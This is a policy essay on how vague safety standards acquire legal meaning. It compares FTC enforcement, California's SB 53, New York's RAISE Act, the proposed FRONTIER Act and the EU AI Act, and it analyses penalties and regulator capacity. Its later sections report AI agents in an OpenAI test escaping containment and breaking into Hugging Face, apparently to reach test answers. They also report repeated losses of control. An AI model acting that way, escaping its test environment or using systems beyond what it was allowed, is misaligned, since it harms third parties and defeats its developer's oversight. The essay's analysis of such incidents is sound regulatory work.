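The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In 1994 Congress specified that a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In the early 2000s the FTC began to bring cases against companies for failing to take "reasonable" measures to protect data. By 2018 it had brought more than 60, and nearly all had ended in settlements.

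A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but lawyers read the FTC's complaints to learn what the agency dislikes. The hotel company Wyndham objected that it lacked fair notice of what the law required. The Third Circuit disagreed in 2015, noting that the FTC had published a guide for businesses and its complaints in earlier cases. Companies therefore had to treat these documents as a warning, although no judge had ruled on most of them.

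LabMD, a small medical testing company, refused to settle with the FTC. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people, and the FTC filed a complaint in 2013. The agency's own administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the FTC had shown that harm was possible but not that it was likely. The commissioners overruled him the next year, reasoning that a small chance of injury can be enough if the possible injury is large.

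The Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD in 2018. The court assumed that the company's security lapse had been unfair, but objected that the order required a reasonable security program without telling LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific, so a judge could not have told whether LabMD was obeying it. LabMD had already stopped operating in 2014, which it blamed partly on the cost of fighting the FTC.

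This defeat for the FTC may have improved enforcement. From 2019 the agency wrote more specific orders that required safeguards such as staff training, access controls and encryption. Such orders are easier for a company to follow and for a court to enforce, but like other rules, they can go out of date.

### How vague phrases get their meaning

Most of these phrases took more than a decade to acquire a fairly clear meaning, and some still lack one.

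| Phrase | Who supplied the meaning | How long it took | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable risk" (US chemicals) | Fifth Circuit, then Congress and the EPA | 15 years to the asbestos ruling; still disputed after 50 | Looser in 1991, stricter in 2016, uncertain now |
| "Reasonably foreseen" uses (US chemicals) | EPA | Three versions of the procedures in about ten years | Broader in 2024; narrower in the latest proposal |
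| "Significant" risk (US workplaces) | Supreme Court, then OSHA | 10 years to the ruling, 17 to a lasting benzene limit | Looser at first, then back to OSHA's original limit |
| "Reasonably practicable" (UK) | Court of Appeal, then the regulator's guidance | 38 years | Strict and stable |
| "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" (EU machinery) | EU legislators and standards bodies | 17 years to a legal definition | Stricter |
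| "Reasonably foreseeable" effects (US environmental review) | White House council, courts and Congress | 55 years to *Seven County* | Broader for decades, then narrower |
| "Reasonable" data security (US) | FTC settlements, then the Eleventh Circuit | About 16 years to *LabMD* | Stricter through settlements, then more specific |

Guidance is the fastest way to spell out what a phrase like "reasonably foreseeable" means, and officials can correct it when they learn something new. A new government can also reverse it, as the EPA's changing procedures suggest. Britain's risk thresholds have lasted longer, perhaps because they add detail to a test that judges had already settled.

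A code of practice gives companies something definite to follow, and it would be unfair to punish them for following official advice. But they may keep following the code after the evidence has changed. A British government code of 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels for noise at work. Textile workers who had lost some of their hearing at lower noise levels later sued. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that ordinary employers had been entitled to rely on the code until the end of the 1980s.

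Settlements also affect which questions judges get to decide. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that organizations that are often in court have an advantage because they can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent. Someone with a single case just wants the best result in it. Published decisions may therefore come to favor frequent litigants, even if every judge is fair. Regulators are frequent litigants too, so the FTC could develop its view of reasonable security for years before a company with little left to lose took it to court.

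The burden of proof often matters most when the science is uncertain. In the earlier example of the $100 billion accident, nobody could tell whether the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. An American agency that had to prove a significant risk would probably lose that case, and so would a British employer that had to prove gross disproportion, even though both laws are about what is reasonable. Putting the burden on companies makes a vague safety standard harder to evade but also makes over-enforcement easier, because a small firm that made a sensible decision may not have the records to prove it.

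## What foreseeable risk means in frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so judges and regulators have not had time to give its vague phrases fairly settled meanings, as some older safety laws now have. For now we have to work from the wording of the new laws and one real test, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. California said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but two months later the state sued OpenAI over the incident under much older laws.

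### "Foreseeable and material risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The word "foreseeable" in SB 53 probably excludes very little. In an accident case, a judge asks whether a careful person would have anticipated the harm. SB 53 applies the word to a risk before any harm has happened, and it names the dangers, including unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. A developer can hardly claim that a danger described in the law was unforeseeable, but it can still claim that its own model could not cause that kind of harm, or is very unlikely to.

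That makes "material" more important than "foreseeable", and SB 53 does not define it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. A developer that considers only the probability could call the risk immaterial. A developer that multiplies the two figures gets an expected loss of ten lives and may well call it material. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about "material" facts, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. California's courts could read SB 53 the same way, but the law's definitions don't require them to.

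The restriction to a "single incident" could also exclude large losses spread across many attacks. If agents stole $5 million from each of 1,000 businesses in separate attacks, the total loss would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. The state would have to persuade a court that the series counts as one incident.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Legislators added exemptions like this while narrowing the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The exemption is reasonable when a model only repeats a textbook. But a model may be dangerous because it can assemble facts from hundreds of papers into a workable plan, and its developer could argue that each fact was already public.

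New York and Illinois use much the same definition, but New York's legislature first passed a version that dealt more directly with people who misuse a model. That version made a developer responsible for harm someone else inflicted only if the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. This would have protected developers from blame for very unlikely misuse. The current text requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which leaves judges to decide how far a criminal's choices reduce the developer's share of the blame.

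The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, keeps California's phrase and both thresholds. It covers help with weapons if that help is "not publicly available", whereas California requires "expert-level assistance". It also adds cyber weapons to the list.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", under a definition that requires the risk to be "present or impending". The drafters presumably meant a disaster that is about to happen, but a risk can be present for years without causing one. On a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend any model that currently poses a catastrophic risk, even if the disaster is far off. A court might well reject that reading because it would make the word "imminent" pointless, but the company would have to challenge the order first.

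### How the EU defines systemic risk

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty threshold. It is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely as other companies build on the models.

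The EU AI Act's definition covers some harms that the American texts leave out, such as violations of privacy on a huge scale. Because it includes "actual" effects, the Commission can also rely on harm that has already happened without proving that anyone should have expected it. But a company cannot tell from the Act how large an effect has to be to count.

The Code of Practice turns the definition into a procedure. A company that signs its safety chapter must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for any other systemic risks its model could pose. The company then works out how each harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the results with acceptance criteria it set in its own safety framework.

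For the four mandatory risks, the criteria have to include measurable levels of capability. A company might, for example, set one level at the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The company has to allow a safety margin for error in its tests, and it may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The company still sets its own criteria. But the AI Act separately requires it to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, so the Commission can argue that the criteria are too lax even if the company follows them.

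### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act would go further and give federal officials a test of how much risk is acceptable. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. Government-licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, would apply this test to the largest developers.

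The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a model will bring $10 billion of benefits in a year and could contribute to a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe in the year | Expected loss | Do the benefits outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Yes, by 100 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Yes, by 10 to 1 |
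| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | No, they are equal |
| 1 in 20 | $50 billion | No, the loss is five times as large |

An auditor who assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe that year would ask for no further safeguards, while one who assumes 1 in 20 would demand safeguards that cut the risk by more than 80%. Experience would do little to show which auditor was right, because even at 1 in 20 the model has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. Yet the bill would require the government to revoke an auditor's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the acceptable level, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

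Benefits are almost as hard to estimate. If the developer persuades the auditor that its model will speed up medical research and bring $100 billion in benefits, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to existing models, which may already provide most of them. It also does not specify what to do if the benefits go mainly to customers while the risk falls on everyone.

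Comparing totals also allows a very useful model to carry a large risk that its developer could cheaply reduce. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that chance. The Hand formula from negligence law would require the developer to adopt the safeguard, because it costs far less than the $500 million of expected loss it would prevent. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not require it, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk.

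The same test could also be too strict. A model worth $50 million a year would fail if an auditor thought it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion catastrophe, even if competitors already sold models that posed the same danger and blocking this one might make nobody safer. An auditor would avoid both mistakes by asking what each safeguard or restriction would achieve and what it would cost.

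### When a company writes its own standard

SB 53 holds a large developer to its own framework and has no test of acceptable risk. The California State Assembly wrote in an early analysis that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards for these plans".

Suppose two developers each test a model with advanced hacking skills without an outside check, and both models escape. The first had promised in its framework not to run such a test until an outside team confirmed that the model could not reach the internet. It has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The second had promised to "consider appropriate containment measures in light of available evidence". It can say that it did so, and the state would have trouble proving otherwise, although both companies took the same risk.

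Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that the catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", but the text of SB 53 does not support this very well. The legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it put those words in the introductory findings, which explain the law's purpose. The duties that follow are to describe, publish, report, comply with the framework and not mislead. A court can evaluate whether a developer kept its promises, but SB 53 gives it no clear basis for finding those promises inadequate.

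A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval and has 30 days to publish the change. It could loosen a safeguard, run a risky experiment the next day and tell the public four weeks later.

Self-written standards have some force. A company must address every required topic, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies. Customers, journalists and rival companies can read its framework, and a nearly empty one is embarrassing. A state-written standard might also have fixed the wrong test in law for years. But publicity only works if outsiders can tell whether a company follows its framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

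The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by requiring the new Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The effect would depend on whether those requirements covered the strength of safeguards or only the headings a framework must contain.

### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models during a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or hosted applications.

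The break-in hurt no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only SB 53's clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it.

That clause covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It exempts behavior during a test only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, so the exception probably would not apply. The state could also argue that a joint attack by hundreds of agents on another company is good evidence of increased risk.

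It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI or merely got past its barriers. An agent can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone, just as a burglar can climb through an unlocked window. If the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitors, the state would have a better case for demanding a report. California's reading of its law was therefore reasonable, but other readings may have been reasonable too.

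Other texts would have produced different answers.

| Text | What triggers a report | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the deception clause applied |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Essentially the same events | Same answer, with a 72-hour deadline |
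| FRONTIER Act | Any loss of control of a frontier model | Almost certainly |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches connected with a model, among other things | Probably, within five days, if the Code applies to experimental models |

The missing report may not have mattered much in this case, because OpenAI publicly announced the incident on July 21. But the company later told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and the state alleges that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. SB 53's narrow definition probably did more harm by allowing companies to keep such events to themselves. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

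The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because its list of incidents sets no minimum for either "loss of control" or the amount of harm. If an agent ignored an instruction to stop and kept working harmlessly for another minute, a cautious lawyer might advise reporting it. Officials could then receive thousands of trivial reports and miss important ones.

A better trigger might be a model gaining unauthorized access to a system outside the company. That would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without requiring anybody to be hurt, and it would exclude an agent that misbehaved inside a properly sealed test. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards".

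### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued on November 16. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code covers public nuisances, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people.

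SB 53 could still be relevant because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute, and two of the state's allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. He also says the company misled the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

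The Unfair Competition Law is easier to use than SB 53 on both points. An internal policy may not be part of the published framework, in which case breaking it does not violate SB 53. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to. Neither of the older laws requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

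The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet deliberately removed or omitted protections while experimenting with them. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

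The earlier escapes are the most persuasive of these facts, if the state can prove them, because a company whose agents have already escaped has good reason to expect it to happen again. Bonta also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This is weaker evidence, because it shows that OpenAI expected people to use AI for hacking, not that it expected this test environment to fail. As in older negligence cases, a harm looks more foreseeable the more broadly one describes it.

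OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

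OpenAI's point about other labs deserves some weight, because a company that invests in finding and publishing its own failures should not end up worse off than one that never looks. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. The California Attorney General's Office also said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

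In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. It added, in a statement quoted by *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". That statement would make it much harder to call a second break-in unforeseeable. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew before the first, and companies would be slower to fix problems if judges treated every improvement as an admission of fault.

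### What older laws can do that SB 53 cannot

The lawsuit shows that a narrow AI law need not leave a gap, as long as it does not displace older laws. California's frontier AI law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident, but the state can still ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged practices.

Penalties under broad laws can also be unpredictable. The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a judge counted the 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians who relied on it, the maximum total would be $5 billion.

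The second approach has precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set only $1,250 per violation but counted hundreds of thousands of marketing materials and other communications as violations.

Nuisance law can be slow to apply to a new problem. Santa Clara County sued manufacturers of lead paint in 2000, and other local governments later joined. They won a $1.15 billion judgment in 2014, an appeals court narrowed it in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The appeals court also required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the danger when they promoted the paint, which may be why Bonta stresses what OpenAI knew as well as what it could have foreseen. A frontier model is likely to be obsolete long before a case like that ends, although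 a judge can grant a temporary order sooner.

Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law too, though they must have lost money or property and cannot collect the civil penalties. In November 2026, four organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX for an injunction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

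Such a statement is poor evidence of what a company should have foreseen about a particular test. Amodei was talking about the future of AI, not the chance that one model would break into one company. Using his statement in court could also undermine SB 53, which depends on developers disclosing what worries them. Careful lawyers will advise developers to publish fewer warnings if each one helps somebody sue.

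This danger is limited because courts usually judge foreseeability by what a competent person in the company's position would have anticipated, so keeping quiet would not protect a developer that ignored an obvious hazard. If the developer had privately expected an accident while reassuring customers, its silence could also become part of a fraud claim. A judge could reduce the harm to openness by giving more weight to specific evidence, such as an earlier escape from the same test environment, than to general predictions about AI.

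### Europe's research exemption

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters described on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

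The EU's Code of Practice lists cyberattacks and loss of control as systemic risks, so the EU would not have to reinterpret an old law to cover such events. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption means the AI Act does not cover the tests.

OpenAI has a serious argument that the Act did not yet apply to its agents, because they were running on experimental versions. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release.

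The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agents reached the internet. That argument is probably unconvincing, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI intended to keep its agents inside.

A stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale or use. The word "development" would seem to serve little purpose if nothing a company does before release counts. Similarly, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and they treat later versions that the same company builds from that run as part of the same model. An experimental version of a model that was already on sale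 would then fall under the Act, while an entirely new model might not. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

There are good reasons for a research exemption. Developers have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and a university or small company should not need a full compliance department to try an idea. A researcher who finds that a model can hack a network inside a sealed environment has done the public a service. These reasons are much weaker once the experiment reaches somebody else's computers, because the owner bears any harm without having agreed to take part.

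Timing may also be a problem for the Commission, which gained its powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Although their duties had begun a year earlier, the companies would probably object to a fine for something that happened before the Commission could impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company continued to test models without adequate containment after August 2.

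## What an agency can enforce with the staff, information and penalties it has

A law can clearly forbid what a company did and still change nothing, if the company expects to escape punishment or to pay less than it gained. Economists use a simple test for this, which comes from Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

p × F > S

where p is the chance that the state catches and punishes it, F is the penalty, and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule.

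### When breaking the rule pays

An imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue promises in its safety framework to run certain tests before every release. The tests would delay its new model by four weeks, and each week of delay would cost $25 million in lost profit, so the company would save $100 million by skipping them.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a company that gains $100 million from a violation keeps $99 million even if it is certain to pay. To cancel the gain, California would have to prove 100 separate violations and collect the full penalty for each. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $600 million on a turnover of $20 billion. A fine that large deters the company if it thinks the chance of paying is more than one in six.

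A one-in-six chance of a penalty is harder to achieve than it sounds, because officials must notice the breach, bring a case and win it. If the chances of those steps are 50%, 50% and 80%, the combined chance is 20%, barely above the one in six needed. Officials may also ask for much less than the maximum, and the company may not pay for years. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, a $600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to paying about $373 million today.

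| Penalty the company expects | Cost to it today | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| SB 53, 12 violations | $12 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| EU maximum, paid at once | $600 million | 17% |
| EU maximum, paid after five years | $373 million | 27% |
| A fifth of the EU maximum, paid at once | $120 million | 83% |
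| A fifth of the EU maximum, paid after five years | $75 million | Not even certainty is enough |

Large fines can also make developers too cautious. Suppose the developer runs all its tests but still sees a 5% chance that officials will wrongly find them inadequate and fine it $600 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If another week of testing would remove that risk for $25 million, the developer will pay for it, even if the extra tests make nobody safer. This is most likely when the standard is vague, because even a careful company cannot be sure it has done enough.

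### Reputation and court orders

The formula leaves out how customers respond. If a public finding against our developer would cost it $200 million in lost business, a 50% chance of that finding would offset the whole gain from skipping the tests. SB 53 relies heavily on this kind of pressure because its fines are small for the companies it covers.

Whether customers react may depend on who was hurt. The economists John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties that British financial regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the companies' share prices fell by nearly nine times as much as the fines would explain, but there was no sign of reputational loss when it had harmed other people. Most victims of a catastrophic AI accident would be neither customers of the developer nor investors in it. A business that finds a model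 useful has little reason to cancel its contract because the developer skipped a test for loss of control, unless the business fears for its own systems.

Unlike a fine, a court order can take away the gain itself. If a judge blocks the next release until the company has run the missing tests, the company loses the four weeks it saved by skipping them, whatever the maximum fine is. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to do something similar without going to court first. According to Christoph's guide to these powers, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. It can also accept a company's promises to address a systemic risk, make them legally binding, and close the matter.

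Ordering a company to withdraw a widely used model can do far more damage than a fine if officials are wrong, because it would disrupt every business that depends on the model. An agency that doubts its own evidence therefore has good reason to hesitate. It needs technical staff to judge when to hold back as well as when to impose a severe penalty.

### How a breach comes to light

Incident reports take an agency the least work to gather, because companies write them. Companies in California usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The weakness is that companies must report their own failures. If a company thinks nobody else will find out, the same calculation applies as before, and the maximum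 penalty SB 53 can add for not reporting is $1 million. Someone must also decide which reports deserve attention, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

The Commission can also demand technical documentation and other compliance records from any provider of a general-purpose model. If the company refuses or gives misleading answers, the maximum fine is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For our imaginary developer that is $200 million, a third of the maximum fine for breaking the safety rules. A company with something serious to hide might prefer the smaller fine, although officials could treat its refusal as a reason to investigate further.

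Agencies do not always get the information they demand. California sued over the Hugging Face break-in without full details of similar incidents. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI refused to provide those details. The company may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as information about security flaws it had not yet fixed.

Access to a model lets officials check what the company says about it. The Commission can evaluate a model through its programming interface or ask for the source code when documents are not enough, or when the EU's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts from the panel to help. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the panel has 60 members and held its first meeting shortly before the powers took effect. These tests reveal little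 about an experimental model that the company has not disclosed.

Employees can reveal things that no outsider would think to ask for. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and separate channels for the public and for businesses that build on the models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to keep an internal channel for anonymous reports and lets employees recover their legal fees if they win a retaliation case. But shortly before the bill passed, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) noted that it was not clear who would enforce these protections.

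SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers. When a whistleblower's information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is small compared with what a senior researcher at a leading lab risks by speaking up. Rewards also attract weak complaints, which take up staff time.

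Outsiders find some breaches on their own, as Hugging Face did. Watchdog groups can compare what a company promised with what it published, even though they cannot see inside the company.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project did this in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. Forlini reported that the framework commits the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model is supposed to receive a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines the safeguards it needs.

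OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying reports assigned a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices correspond to legal requirements. OpenAI had not hidden Astra's cyber risk, which it rated "critical", the highest level under the older policy.

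This answer works for cyber offense, where leaving out a number from one to three is a minor fault if the company tested the model, published the result and applied suitable safeguards. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. Leaving the risk unassessed under both policies would be a substantive failure, and OpenAI's agents had demonstrated the danger in July.

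The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the state counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately, for a total of 12 violations. A proportionate penalty would probably give little weight to the missing cyber tiers and most of the weight to loss of control.

Two weeks after the allegations, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but by early December California had not announced a penalty case under SB 53. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

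This episode is a reason not to treat detection as the main obstacle, since a small nonprofit found the gap by reading public documents and any lawyer could check it. Deciding whether Astra could escape its developer's control is much harder and needs people who can test the model. An agency without such people will tend to enforce what it can check, so it may over-enforce by pursuing companies over missing labels while overlooking a tidy report based on poor tests.

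### Who would do the checking

The EU's AI Office is the largest regulator in this field. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, it had more than 140 staff in spring 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The two units that matter most for enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, together had 71 people when the new powers began in August. The Commission expected to add about 40 more posts in 2027.

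That would bring the two units to about 111 people. According to Christoph, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The shortfall is probably larger than 49 people, because the Digital Omnibus also puts the office in charge of many products that AI companies build on their own models.

The EU AI Office has struggled to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million that the UK's AI Security Institute started with. At least two people had left the office for the institute that year. Part of the attraction was money, and part was that the British government had freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

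The US center that tests frontier models is far smaller than its British counterpart. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure. The director hired in April lasted only days, and the next one resigned within months. The center has stopped publishing its reports.

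Others give somewhat higher figures for the center's budget, perhaps because they count different things. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, gives $11 million. The think tank IFP gives $15 million and estimates that the center needs at least $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

The administration has asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million for fiscal year 2027 and to fund 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). White House science director Michael Kratsios had told Congress in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. But on September 30, the day before that fiscal year began, NIST stated on its website that the team assessing frontier models was not hiring.

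California has legal powers but few people assigned to this law. While the legislature was considering SB 53, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. The estimate included handling incident reports, which later became the job of the Office of Emergency Services, so the department may now need less. But the title page of the OpenAI complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as the entire estimated staff, which included analysts and secretaries.

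California's Office of Emergency Services has 533 positions in emergency management and 257 in public safety communications, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). Most of its work concerns emergencies such as wildfires and 911 calls, so its size is almost no evidence of whether it can judge an AI incident. New York's office does not begin enforcing its law until January 2027. Large developers fund that office, so its budget should be less exposed to cuts elsewhere in the state government.

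| Body | Staff | Money | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140; 71 in the two main enforcement units | €46.5 million in 2025 | Documents, model access and changes to a model, with fines from the Commission |
| US center (CAISSI) | 34 new NIST posts requested for 2027 | $10 million to $15 million a year | Nothing; developers volunteer |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year, on ABC News's comparison | Nothing; developers volunteer |
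| California Attorney General | Eight posts in the 2025 estimate | $2 million a year in the same estimate | Answers to subpoenas; penalties and orders through a court |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 533 in emergency management of all kinds | $271 million for that work | Incident reports and risk summaries |
| New York's oversight office | Enforcement begins in 2027 | Fees from large developers | Incident reports, and disclosure statements backed by daily fines |

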